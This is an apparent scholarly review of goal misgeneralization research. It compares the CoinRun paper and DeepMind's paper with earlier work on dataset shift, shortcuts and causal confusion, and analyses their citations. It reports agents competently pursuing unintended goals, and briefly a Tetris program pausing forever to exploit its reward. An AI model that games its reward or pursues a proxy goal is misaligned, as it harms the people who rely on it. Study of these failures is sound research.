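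"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tested for underspecification by training the same system several times and changing only an arbitrary detail, such as the random seed. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which probe one kind of behaviour with specially chosen inputs. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. These were all prediction tasks, so none involved an agent that could competently pursue an unintended goal.

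CoinRun fits their description of the cause better than their description of the symptom, since all ten training runs produced agents that ran right. More than one behaviour was consistent with the training data, but the training method produced the same one every time. Agents in the colour-or-shape maze varied more. A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes some unusual cases among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line. Two of them did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, and another did worse than a random policy when the lines were pure red, green or blue.

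Geirhos and colleagues came close to the later distinction between goals and capabilities. They sort decision rules into nested groups: some rules fit the training examples, fewer also work on new examples of the same kind, and only the intended rule still works when the data change. A shortcut passes the first two tests and fails the third. They called this "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", rather than a failure to learn or to generalize at all. In one of their examples, a network labels an abstract pattern as a guitar with high certainty, which shows that it has generalized very widely but not in a way that anyone wanted.

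They also noted that the design of a network can rule out a shortcut. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, would not have learned to tell stars from moons by their position. The CoinRun agent's network was also convolutional, but this did not stop it from learning to run right, because running right takes no knowledge of where anything is on the screen.

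Their clearest case of competence is that of rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling similar colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint. The story is weak evidence because it comes from a colleague's recollection of the early 1990s. Also, when the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats lost the ability rather than heading competently for something else.

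The reinforcement learning examples in the same article don't fill this gap. In one, a program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, which was competent behavior but exploited a flaw in the reward. In the other, robots trained in simulation tend to do worse in the real world, which is usually a loss of skill.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a related failure in systems that act. In its example, a network learns to drive by copying a human, and its camera shows both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. On the road, it then brakes only if the light is already on. A second network that cannot see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians and drives well, although it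 has less information.

De Haan and colleagues created the same problem in several standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games, by adding the previous action to the learner's input. All the networks predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. But when they took control, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the networks given the previous action played worse than the others even though they predicted the expert's moves better. De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from other researchers, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. A network given the car's recent path covered 145 units on those researchers' distance measure, compared with 269 for one without it, and had almost twice as many collisions.

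As far as the results show, these learners lost their competence. De Haan and colleagues measured how much reward the learners lost and did not examine whether they were pursuing anything else. Under the ICML paper's definition, a car that brakes because it was already braking looks more like a device with a table of reactions than an agent with a goal.

The remedy that De Haan and colleagues proposed supports the sceptic more directly. They trained one network to represent many candidate policies, each relying on a different subset of the inputs. They then asked the expert what to do in the situations where the candidates disagreed most, and used the answers to choose a policy. Three years later, Shah and colleagues suggested a similar protection against goal misgeneralization, in which the system keeps all the functions that fit the training data and defers to humans when those functions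 disagree.

Imitation learning can also, at least hypothetically, produce a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee with a bowl always beside the cup. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and it would still grasp the cup every time in training. If someone moved the bowl, the robot would presumably reach just as smoothly for an empty spot on the table. "Causal confusion" and "goal misgeneralization" would describe this failure equally well.

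Researchers have already argued about whether causal confusion was a new problem. Spencer and colleagues argued that it was "simply another manifestation of covariate shift". In their explanation, when a learner brakes by mistake, its next input includes that braking, so it brakes again and drifts into situations that the expert never demonstrated. If the learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations like those the expert demonstrated, its total error over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$ instead of $T\epsilon$.

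They also objected to the causal language. A true confounder would make $P(a\mid s)$, the observed link between a situation $s$ and an action $a$, differ from $P(a\mid \operatorname{do}(s))$, the link an experimenter would find by setting $s$ deliberately. They found no such confounder in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, because the learner could observe every variable. With unlimited data covering every situation, plain copying would have worked. They attributed the failures to limited data, or to a model too simple to express the expert's rule.

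A sceptic about goal misgeneralization can make nearly the same argument, but settling on a name did not solve the problem in imitation learning. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the whole family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". So far, each variety has needed either its own fix or a burdensome return to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one variety works for another. Saying that the failure was already known is therefore a claim about who described it first, and doesn't imply that anyone knew how to prevent it.

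### Earlier reinforcement learning agents

Researchers had also already documented spurious correlations in reinforcement learning. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. Maps of the pixels that influenced an agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which change as the player advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real, though small compared with the gap between training and test rewards.

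The same paper has a mathematical version of the tie. Let $s$ be the true state of the game and suppose that the best action is $Ps$, for some matrix $P$. The agent does not see $s$ itself. It sees $W_c s$, which encodes the state in the same way on every level, together with $W_\theta s$, which encodes it differently on each level $\theta$. Both matrices have orthonormal columns, so $W_c^{\top}W_c$ and $W_\theta^{\top}W_\theta$ are identity matrices. If the agent trains on a single level, then for any number $\alpha$ the policy

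$$a = \alpha P W_c^{\top}(W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\,P W_\theta^{\top}(W_\theta s) = Ps$$

always chooses the best action. Only $\alpha = 1$ carries over to other levels. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, cannot remove the unwanted second part. This is the ambiguity of CoinRun in a single formula, published about a year and a half before the 2021 preprint.

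The resemblance ends on a new level $\theta'$, where the second part of the formula becomes $(1-\alpha)PW_\theta^{\top}W_{\theta'}s$. Since the two matrices are random and unrelated, this amounts to adding noise to the agent's actions. The agent gets worse at the task but doesn't pursue anything else. The Sonic agents couldn't have revealed a rival goal such as "go right" either, because going right earned the reward. Song and colleagues also trained networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place. These networks scored 9 or 10 points in training and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new levels, but the paper reports only the scores.

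By 2022, other researchers treated the general point as background. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) appeared three months before the ICML paper and remarks in passing that many policies might fit the observed data but few capture the true mechanisms of the task.

By then, researchers had also found causal confusion in learned rewards. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, summarizes experiments on three robot tasks in which a system had to infer the reward function from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. The system misidentified the true reward even when it had a large number of comparisons. Such a mistake about what people want is close to a wrong goal, but in these experiments the learned reward itself was wrong, whereas the CoinRun agent trained on a correct one.

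An experiment from 2017 is harder to distinguish from the later ones. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues used reinforcement learning at DeepMind to train agents in a simulated 3D room. An agent received a one-word instruction, saw two objects, and earned 10 points for bumping into the right one or lost 10 for bumping into the wrong one. Some words were ambiguous. "Dax", for example, always referred to a black pencil, and no other black objects or pencils appeared in training.

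By the end of successful training, the agents could walk directly to the objects and reliably identify the one they had learned to find. In the test, the agent heard "dax" and had to choose between two objects, such as a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose by colour. To get a marked preference for shape, the team had to train an agent on 20 shape words and no colour words.

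This design is almost the same as the ICML team's maze with the yellow gem and the red line. In both, a reinforcement learning agent learns from examples in which colour and shape always agree. When the two conflict, the agent can still navigate, and it follows one of them. Hill and colleagues did not call either answer wrong, because they wanted to compare the agent with infants, who tend to assume that a new word refers to an object's shape. But the ICML team's judgement was also qualified, since choosing the gem was a failure only if the designers had wanted lines.

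The ICML paper's claim to be first is therefore safest when limited to the first explicit demonstration. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues were apparently the first to set out to show a trained agent competently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, and the CoinRun and cheese maze experiments show this more clearly than anything in the earlier papers. Before 2021, though, other agents had already competently resolved an ambiguity in their training in one direction.

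### The dispute over image classifiers

The two teams disagree about how broadly goal misgeneralization applies. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because goals and capabilities are hard to tell apart in an image classifier. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues apply the term to four classifiers that other researchers built.

Shah and colleagues describe the capability that survived in four image classifiers as "image feature detection". The first was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, so its misgeneralized goal was to detect rulers. The second predicted pneumonia more often for X-rays from hospitals whose patients were in worse health, so its goal was to detect the hospital. The third, a widely criticized attempt to identify criminals from their faces, may have detected smiles. The fourth was supposed to tell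 wolves from huskies, but it labelled any picture with snow as a wolf, because its makers had deliberately chosen training data with snow in every picture of a wolf.

This reading considerably strengthens the sceptic's case. If the four studies, which date from 2016 to 2018, count as examples of goal misgeneralization, researchers had demonstrated it years before the CoinRun experiments and called it a spurious correlation. Only the narrower claim to the first explicit examples in deep reinforcement learning would still hold.

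The DeepMind definition also does not clearly exclude any shortcuts. The snow detector could probably learn to tell wolves from huskies with a little extra training, so it is capable of the intended goal. In the test, it does badly at that goal but well at another, finding snow. Almost any classifier that relies on one recognizable feature would meet the definition for the same reasons.

The four cases differ, however. Snow distinguished the wolves throughout training, so a snow detector and a wolf detector scored equally well in training, as the two policies did in CoinRun. In the X-ray case, the share of patients with pneumonia varies between hospitals, so knowing the hospital improves the prediction, and a classifier that looked only at the lungs would probably have scored somewhat lower in training. D'Amour and colleagues would call that a structural failure, as they do for the inked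 skin lesions, which come from a study that Shah and colleagues mention alongside the rulers. Shah and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to feedback that is consistent with several goals, so their account fits the wolves better than the X-rays.

### Goals, features and the scale of harm

One way to test whether "goal" adds anything to "feature" is to compare what each word helps to predict. For the wolf classifier, "it is trying to detect snow" and "it responds to snow" predict the same label for every picture. But an agent heading for the upper right corner of a maze has to turn left in some mazes and right in others, and its goal predicts those turns even in mazes that nobody has tried. CoinRun is in between, because the agent's run to the right could also be described as a reflex.

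Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains its behaviour well enough. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1903 for interpreting animal behaviour.

Some of the agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* support this view. The two that did not prefer white to yellow apparently ignored the blue part of the image. A screen makes yellow from red and green light and white by adding blue, so an agent that ignores blue cannot tell a white line from a yellow one. This explains the behaviour, whereas saying that the agent "wants" white and yellow equally would only restate it. Another agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, which no ranking of goals can produce. But these agents were outliers. In Brown and Young's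 separate experiments, other agents made orderly choices, which suggests that a ranking of goals describes many agents quite well.

Shah and colleagues' simplest example shows what a sceptic would gain and lose by dropping the word. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are $(-1, -5, -3)$, so she dislikes all three. The assistant learns $(1, -5, 2)$, which would mean she likes expensive flights and flying at night.

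Both sets of weights explain what she did. In one case, she chose the first of these three flights:

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Each of her two recorded choices has the highest score in both columns, so the assistant has no reason to doubt its weights. When it then books a flight on its own, it picks the worst one available by her standards.

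Mathematically, this is a set of inequalities with too few constraints to determine the weights. D'Amour and colleagues introduce underspecification with a similar example, a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The cause can be described without the word "goal". The assistant's later behaviour is harder to describe without it, because the assistant searches for the flight that scores highest under its mistaken weights. A broken assistant that booked at random would choose the worst flight only some of the time.

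The main reply to the sceptic is that the term "dataset shift" alone would not tell an engineer which outcome to expect. Shah and colleagues' experiment with the anti-expert supports this. The agent followed the anti-expert, but when they turned the same agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place. Both changes are dataset shift. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns a reward of 0 or 1 in that world, so only the competent failure, following the anti-expert, was much worse than having no agent at all.

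A sceptic can answer that classifiers also do worse than guessing. If a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them, and the test pictures showed wolves on grass and huskies in snow, it would get every picture wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right. But those errors don't affect one another, whereas an agent's actions build on one another, and better navigation brings it sooner to places where it should not be. Koch, Langosco and colleagues made this argument in 2021, writing that an agent with an incorrect objective becomes more dangerous the more capable it is.

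The reply is consistent with the sceptic's account of the cause and justifies the separate name by the consequences. How much those consequences matter depends on what the system can do.

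## What the 2021 preprint and its 2022 conference version cited

The sceptic's case rests on research that mostly existed before the CoinRun team published anything, so it matters how much of it the team knew and acknowledged, which their reference lists partly show. The May 2021 preprint lists 36 works, and the July 2022 conference version, by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, lists 58. The lists share 24 works, so the team dropped 12 and added 34.

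Researchers sometimes leave out works they know well and cite others they have hardly used, so what the team wrote about a work is better evidence of how much they used it than its presence in the reference list. Five areas matter most for the dispute: the foundations of dataset shift, domain adaptation theory, causal invariance, shortcuts and underspecification, and generalization in reinforcement learning.

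### How the preprint explained the failure

In their preprint, Koch, Langosco and colleagues classed objective robustness failures, their name at the time for goal misgeneralization, as failures of out-of-distribution robustness. They also stated one of the sceptic's main premises, the usual explanation that such failures occur because models learn features that predict well in training but are "brittle to distributional shift, also known as spurious correlations".

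Most of the theory came from a single paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* by David Krueger, Ethan Caballero and others, which the team cited five times in two paragraphs. The preprint describes out-of-distribution robustness as doing as well as possible in the worst of a set $\mathcal{F}$ of environments that a system might meet. If $R_e(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, the aim is

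$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{e\in\mathcal{F}} R_e(\pi)$$

No system can do well on arbitrary inputs, so choosing $\mathcal{F}$ means deciding in advance what might change. For adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, $\mathcal{F}$ usually allows only small changes to the pixels. For CoinRun, it could contain every level where the coin is reachable. An agent that seeks the coin earns 10 points, while one that only runs right earns nothing on levels where it misses the coin, so the coin-seeking agent does better on the worst-case criterion. The team did not specify such a set for its games, but suggested that research into which proxies agents tend to learn could help people choose one.

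The preprint also borrows two of Krueger and colleagues' assumptions about what stays the same when the data distribution shifts. The fixed relationship assumption is that $P(y\mid x)$ never changes, so only covariate shift can occur. The fixed mechanism assumption is that the causal process that produces $y$ never changes, but the processes that produce $x$ may change in any way.

These assumptions differ when the inputs include an effect of $y$. In the three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. If someone sets $X_2$ by hand, $X_1$ still produces $Y$ in the same way, but $X_2$ no longer carries any information about $Y$. $P(Y\mid X_1,X_2)$ therefore changes even though the mechanism that produces $Y$ does not. In CoinRun, the picture on the screen isn't an effect of the reward, so moving the coin is compatible with both assumptions. The team explained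 the assumptions only for supervised learning and did not say how they apply to its games.

The team used work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, to explain why the agent could not identify the right goal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had pointed out in 2000 that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh later separated two causes of this. Representational unidentifiability arises from changes to the reward function that don't affect what the agent should do, such as doubling every reward. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious because it arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would require different behaviour in other environments.

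In CoinRun the agent is in the observer's position, because a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level would produce the same history on every training level. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. The preprint does not cite them, but its authors had reached the same idea through another field. The preprint also reports a remedy from Amin and Singh, who showed that seeing an agent act in environments with different dynamics reduces experimental unidentifiability. Peters and colleagues had similarly used several environments to rule out models that fit only some of them.

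The team called existing research on out-of-distribution robustness "largely complementary" to its own in both the preprint and the conference version. It expected that learning invariant representations from sufficiently diverse environments would help agents find the true causes of their reward. Its own contribution was to distinguish the two ways a model that has learned a spurious correlation can fail.

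### What the team added and dropped

The conference version added several of the dataset-shift works that a sceptic would expect to see. The preprint's 36 references include neither Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues nor *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), in which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros compared image collections that researchers used for training and testing. The conference version cites both. It also cites Geirhos and colleagues on shortcuts, D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Benjamin Recht and others tested image classifiers on newly collected pictures.

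All five works were available when the preprint came out. Another addition, *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Robert Kirk, Amy Zhang and others, first appeared later, in November 2021.

In the conference version, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues list three reasons why training and test data may differ. The training data may not represent the true distribution (citing Torralba and Efros), the distribution may change over time (citing Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues), or an adversary may alter the test data. This is a narrow use of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' 2009 book. Its opening example involves spam that changes over the years, but its methods also apply to many other mismatches. CoinRun fits the first reason best, because the training levels did not include situations in which the two goals conflict.

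The new section on generalization in reinforcement learning covers robots that move from simulation to the real world, policies designed to withstand disturbances, and offline learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data. It also explains how the team's experiments differ from those in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where Karl Cobbe and others introduced the Procgen games. Cobbe and colleagues drew training and test levels from the same distribution, whereas the CoinRun team changed the games so that the test levels came from a different distribution. The preprint had cited a different source for its games, a report by Sharada Mohanty and others on a 2020 Procgen competition.

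Seven of the 12 works that the team dropped concern adversarial attacks. The preprint had a separate paragraph on these attacks and cited ten works on adversarial examples or attacks, three of which remain in the conference version. One of the three is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by Andrew Ilyas and others, who argued that such examples exploit features that really predict the right label but that people do not notice.

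The team also dropped *Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Mohammad Pezeshki, Sékou-Oumar Kaba and others, which may have been the more useful paper for explaining CoinRun. Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one feature that predicts the answer so well that little error remains to drive the learning of other useful features. Similarly, if an agent already collects every coin by running right, training does little to teach it what a coin looks like. This is only an analogy, because Pezeshki and colleagues did not study agents of this kind.

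The table shows how the two lists cover the five areas. Both lists include Martin Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021).

| Area | Preprint, 2021 | Conference version, 2022 | Where the conference version cites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-shift foundations | None | Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues; Torralba and Efros; Recht and colleagues | Related work only |
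| Domain adaptation theory | None | None separately | Nowhere |
| Causal invariance | Arjovsky and colleagues; Krueger and colleagues; Arjovsky's thesis | The same three | The thesis in the introduction, the others in related work |
| Shortcuts and underspecification | Beery and colleagues; Ilyas and colleagues; Pezeshki and colleagues | Beery and colleagues; Ilyas and colleagues; Geirhos and colleagues; D'Amour and colleagues | Ilyas and colleagues in the introduction, Geirhos and colleagues in the account of causes and related work, the others in related work only |
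| Generalization in reinforcement learning | Mohanty and colleagues | Cobbe and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues; works on simulation, robust policies and offline learning | Cobbe and colleagues in the account of causes, the experiments and related work; Kirk and colleagues before the definition and in related work; the others in related work only |

The conference version covers more of the research but explains less of its theory. It drops the preprint's set $\mathcal{F}$, the two assumptions about what stays fixed, and the point that Amin and Singh had found a remedy in varied environments. The preprint's longer explanation is more useful for understanding how the CoinRun failure relates to covariate shift.

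In the conference version's introduction, though, the team concedes more by comparing goal misgeneralization with supervised models that rely on unreliable features and calling both "a form of competent misgeneralization". That is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where the team wrote that earlier work had typically focused on failures of capability. If a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows is misgeneralizing competently, researchers had been studying competent failures for years. The team answered that nobody can cleanly separate goals from capabilities in a classifier. That is a reason to study agents, but it doesn't show that the earlier research concerned only failures of capability.

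### How much the cited work shaped the paper

The reference list in the proceedings gives the pages where the paper cites each work. Most of the dataset-shift research appears only on page 8, in the related-work section. *Agents and Devices* by Orseau and colleagues appears on pages 2, 6, 8, 9 and 13, because the paper's formal definition and the experiment that tests that definition both depend on it.

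The preprint had no formal definition and left a formal account outside the project's scope. It relied on Daniel Dennett's idea of explaining a system by what it seems to want. In the conference version, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues replaced this with a definition based on the comparison between agents and devices. They mentioned two ways to work out how probable a trajectory is for a given goal, one of which comes from inverse reinforcement learning. The definition includes dataset shift only as the condition that something about the environment differs at test time. It doesn't specify the kind of shift or what the agent learned in training that made the shift harmful.

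Because of this omission, an agent that has learned the right goal can still meet the formal condition, which requires only low reward and behaviour that looks more like an agent's than a device's. Suppose an agent has learned to seek the coin, and someone tests it on levels where a wall makes the coin unreachable. The agent may head purposefully for the coin and earn nothing, and so meet the condition. The team's informal definition excludes this case by requiring that the agent appear to optimize a different reward. A formal definition based on research into spurious correlations could have excluded it too, by requiring that the agent follow some feature that was correlated with reward in training but no longer is.

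The team's account of causes does include that requirement, in different words. The team considered a proxy necessary for goal misgeneralization, and this proxy is a spurious correlation with a reward instead of a label. Research on shortcuts most clearly informed the argument in the related claim that agents may prefer proxies built on simpler features. For that claim, the team cited Geirhos and colleagues and a 2018 paper by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and others on why neural networks favour simple functions.

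The ideas for the experiments came mostly from AI safety discussions. The team used the cheese maze to carry out an idea that Evan Hubinger had published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020. Matthew Barnett had proposed the keys-and-chests game there in 2019. Lee Sharkey, a member of the team, conceived the CoinRun demonstration. The environments were modified versions of Procgen games, which came from generalization research.

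The experiments that varied the coin's position come closest to research on invariance. The preprint had already connected these experiments to that research, noting that more diverse training helped agents find the true objective. But the team used ordinary PPO throughout, which maximizes average reward, and did not test invariant risk minimization or risk extrapolation.

A small calculation shows what such a test might have added. One version of risk extrapolation penalizes a model for performing unevenly across its training environments. Put the CoinRun levels with the coin at the end into one environment and those with a random coin into another, and ignore deaths. Let $h$ again be the chance that an agent running right hits a random coin by accident. That agent earns an average of 10 points per level in the first environment and $10h$ in the second, and the variance of these two figures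 is

$$\left(\frac{10-10h}{2}\right)^2 = 25(1-h)^2$$

With $h=0.3$, the variance is 12.25. An agent that seeks the coin earns 10 points in both environments, so its variance is 0 and it incurs no penalty. The size of the penalty doesn't depend on how few random levels there are, although with very few the estimate would be noisy. In ordinary training, by contrast, the average reward lost by running right shrinks as random levels become rarer.

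Someone still has to sort the levels into environments, which requires suspecting that the coin's position matters. Without any random levels, the penalty cannot distinguish the two agents. Risk extrapolation might therefore have made better use of a little variety in CoinRun, but it could not have replaced that variety. This supports the team's description of this research as complementary.

### What neither version cited

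Both reference lists leave out five lines of work that a dataset-shift researcher might have looked for: Shai Ben-David's theory of domain adaptation, Hidetoshi Shimodaira's correction for covariate shift, invariant causal prediction by Peters and colleagues, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's work on transportability, and *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan and colleagues. The conference version partly fills the first two gaps by citing a 2009 book that contains a chapter by Ben-David and another that Shimodaira co-wrote, though the team did not discuss either chapter.

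Ben-David's theory would have given the team a way to state how much the training levels left undetermined. Its best-known result, which applies to classifiers, limits the error of a rule $f$ on test data:

$$\text{error}_{\text{test}}(f) \le \text{error}_{\text{train}}(f) + D + \lambda$$

Here $D$ measures how much the disagreement rate between two available rules can differ between training and test data, and $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that any single rule can achieve on both.

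In a simplified version of CoinRun, the only question is where the reward is, and the only two rules allowed are "at the coin" and "at the end of the level". Both rules are always right in training, so the training error is 0. The first is also right in every test level, so $\lambda$ is 0 as well. The rules disagree only in test levels where the coin is somewhere other than the end. If that happens in 90% of test levels, $D$ is 0.9, which matches the test error of the rule "at the end of the level". The theory therefore attributes the whole error to disagreements that training could not reveal. It does not predict whether an agent that follows the wrong rule will run competently to the end or get stuck.

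Shimodaira's weights would have added a precise account of when correction is possible, and invariant causal prediction a statistical test for discarding goals that stop predicting reward in some environments, if the training environments differ in the right way.

Pearl and Bareinboim ask when someone can work out a result for a new setting from data gathered in an old one. They start with a causal diagram that marks where the settings differ. In CoinRun, the coin's position $c$ differs and the rule for reward does not, so one can write the chance of earning the reward by going to the end of a test level as

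$$P_{\text{test}}(\text{reward}\mid \operatorname{do}(\text{end})) = \sum_{c} P(\text{reward}\mid \operatorname{do}(\text{end}), c)\,P_{\text{test}}(c)$$

The training data provide the first factor only when $c$ is the end of the level. For every other position, the designers have to supply it from their knowledge of the game. The formula would have shown that this information was missing, but it would not have helped the agent, which had no access to it.

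The omission of de Haan and colleagues matters more for the question of who came first, because they had already shown that systems that act, not just those that classify, can learn the wrong cause from their training data. Both reference lists also omit the two closest precedents in reinforcement learning, one by Song, Jiang and colleagues and the other by Hill, Clark and colleagues. CoinRun is a clearer case than any of these, but the team's claim to be first would have been more convincing if it had explained how its results differed from these earlier results.

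### The people behind the revision

David Krueger's role makes it hard to argue that the team didn't know the research on dataset shift. The preprint had already relied heavily on his risk extrapolation paper before he joined, so he cannot have introduced the team to the subject. He and Lauro Langosco were both at the University of Cambridge by the time of the conference.

According to the contributions note in the conference version by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, Krueger proposed the experiment that gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. This fits his earlier interest in varied training environments. But he also proposed defining the problem through agents and devices, a definition that does not use invariance, even though he was the team member who had worked on it. He may have thought that invariance could not separate goals from capabilities, but the note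 doesn't give his reasons.

Laurent Orseau, the first author of *Agents and Devices*, ran the grid experiment that tests the definition of agency, following a specification by Langosco and Krueger. He joined after the conference's deadline for adding authors. The proceedings therefore thank him for a contribution "worthy of authorship", and a later version of the paper lists him as an author. His involvement gave the definition of agency more expert support than the team's treatment of dataset shift received.

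Robert Kirk, Adam Gleave and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov commented on drafts of the conference version, for which the team added a reference to Kirk's survey of generalization. Gleave had also commented on the preprint, which cited his work on adversarial policies, a reference the team later dropped. These ties to research on generalization and robustness do not show who suggested which change. The team did not explain why it changed the reference list, and the texts do not attribute any change to the conference's reviewers.

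### From robustness to generalization

The preprint defined out-of-distribution robustness as doing well in the worst of a set of possible environments. The conference version defined it as doing well on test data from a distribution other than the training one, which most researchers call out-of-distribution generalization. The conference version still called goal misgeneralization a type of out-of-distribution "robustness" failure. In the abstract of a later version, the team changed this to "generalization" failure, which suits the definition they were already using.

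The earlier change from "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization" left an error in the sentence that links the paper most directly to invariance research. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues explain how invariant predictors might help a model learn the true cause of its reward, but in the proceedings version they write that this might "increase goal misgeneralization", the opposite of what they clearly meant. Most likely, an earlier draft referred to increasing objective robustness and someone replaced the term without changing the verb. The appendix still uses the labels "OR Failure" and "CR Failure", for objective and capability robustness.

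The same appendix has an unfinished section on unidentifiability. In it, the team describe unidentifiability of the training reward as a central cause of the failure and assert that no reward function is identifiable to a system with general intelligence and strategic awareness. The argument breaks off after the word "Consider", and the section contains no support for the claim about such advanced systems. The section would have been a natural place to connect the team's explanation with the research on underspecification.

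The two versions also describe the work's place in the field differently. The preprint said that, to the team's knowledge, it was the first empirical study of objective robustness, and that objective robustness had not yet been discussed much as a separate category. But it acknowledged that people who work with deep reinforcement learning "may generally be aware that this type of failure is possible", and that a better classification, perhaps one "more grounded in theory", might eventually replace its own. The conference version drops both concessions but keeps the preprint's argument that goal misgeneralization is a natural category in the same way as adversarial examples, because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems.

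The comparison to adversarial examples is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a kind of dataset shift cannot deserve its own name, since adversarial examples are one too and have a large literature. But researchers who study adversarial examples often begin by specifying exactly which changes an attacker may make. The CoinRun team had no comparable description of the changes that make an agent pursue the wrong goal, so they could not yet say in general when to expect the problem.

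The summary on the proceedings website differs again. There, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues claim "the first explicit empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization". The paper's abstract lacks the word "explicit", so its claim to be first is broader and harder to defend. The website's summary also leaves out the sentence about formalizing the distinction between goals and capabilities.

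## What the DeepMind paper cited

The DeepMind paper lists 57 references, one fewer than the conference version of the CoinRun paper. Shah and colleagues left out five standard works on dataset shift that the CoinRun team had cited three months earlier, in July 2022. These are the 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, the papers on invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation, the article on shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues, and Robert Kirk's survey of generalization in reinforcement learning.

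The gap matters more in the DeepMind paper because Shah and colleagues extended goal misgeneralization to every learning system, including the image classifiers that much of dataset-shift theory was about. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues kept to reinforcement learning, and could fairly say that most of the theory concerned a different kind of system.

### A short paragraph on robustness

In their abstract, Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "a specific form of robustness failure for learning algorithms", and in a short paragraph on related work they call it a subproblem of robustness. That paragraph refers readers to a section on distributional shift in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, the paper on underspecification by D'Amour and colleagues, and an appendix on spurious correlations.

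The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* introduces covariate shift and the reweighting of training examples in its section on distributional shift. Readers who follow the DeepMind paper's citation to the agenda can therefore reach the older statistics indirectly. The CoinRun team cited the same agenda, but to explain reward misspecification.

Shah and colleagues cite little dataset-shift research, but because their explanation of goal misgeneralization begins with underspecification, citing D'Amour and colleagues was a good choice.

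The appendix cites the studies behind its classifiers, such as those of skin lesions, pneumonia X-rays, and huskies and wolves, but not the dataset-shift theory that explains their failures. That theory distinguishes cases that the appendix groups together. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and 5% of those from another do. If each pneumonia case from the second hospital counts about eight times, the weighted rate there is also 30%, and recognizing the hospital no longer helps to predict the disease. This weighting could fix the X-ray classifier, at least in principle. No weights can do the same for the wolf classifier, which needs new photographs because its training set had no picture of a wolf without snow.

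| Work or subject | ICML paper | DeepMind paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues on dataset shift | Cited | Not cited |
| Invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation | Cited | Not cited |
| Geirhos and colleagues on shortcuts | Cited | Not cited |
| Kirk's survey of generalization | Cited | Not cited |
| D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification | Cited | Cited |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Cited on reward misspecification | Cited on distributional shift |
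| Studies of lesions, X-rays and wolves | Not cited | Cited in the appendix |
| Pretraining, ensembles and selective classification | Not cited | Cited |

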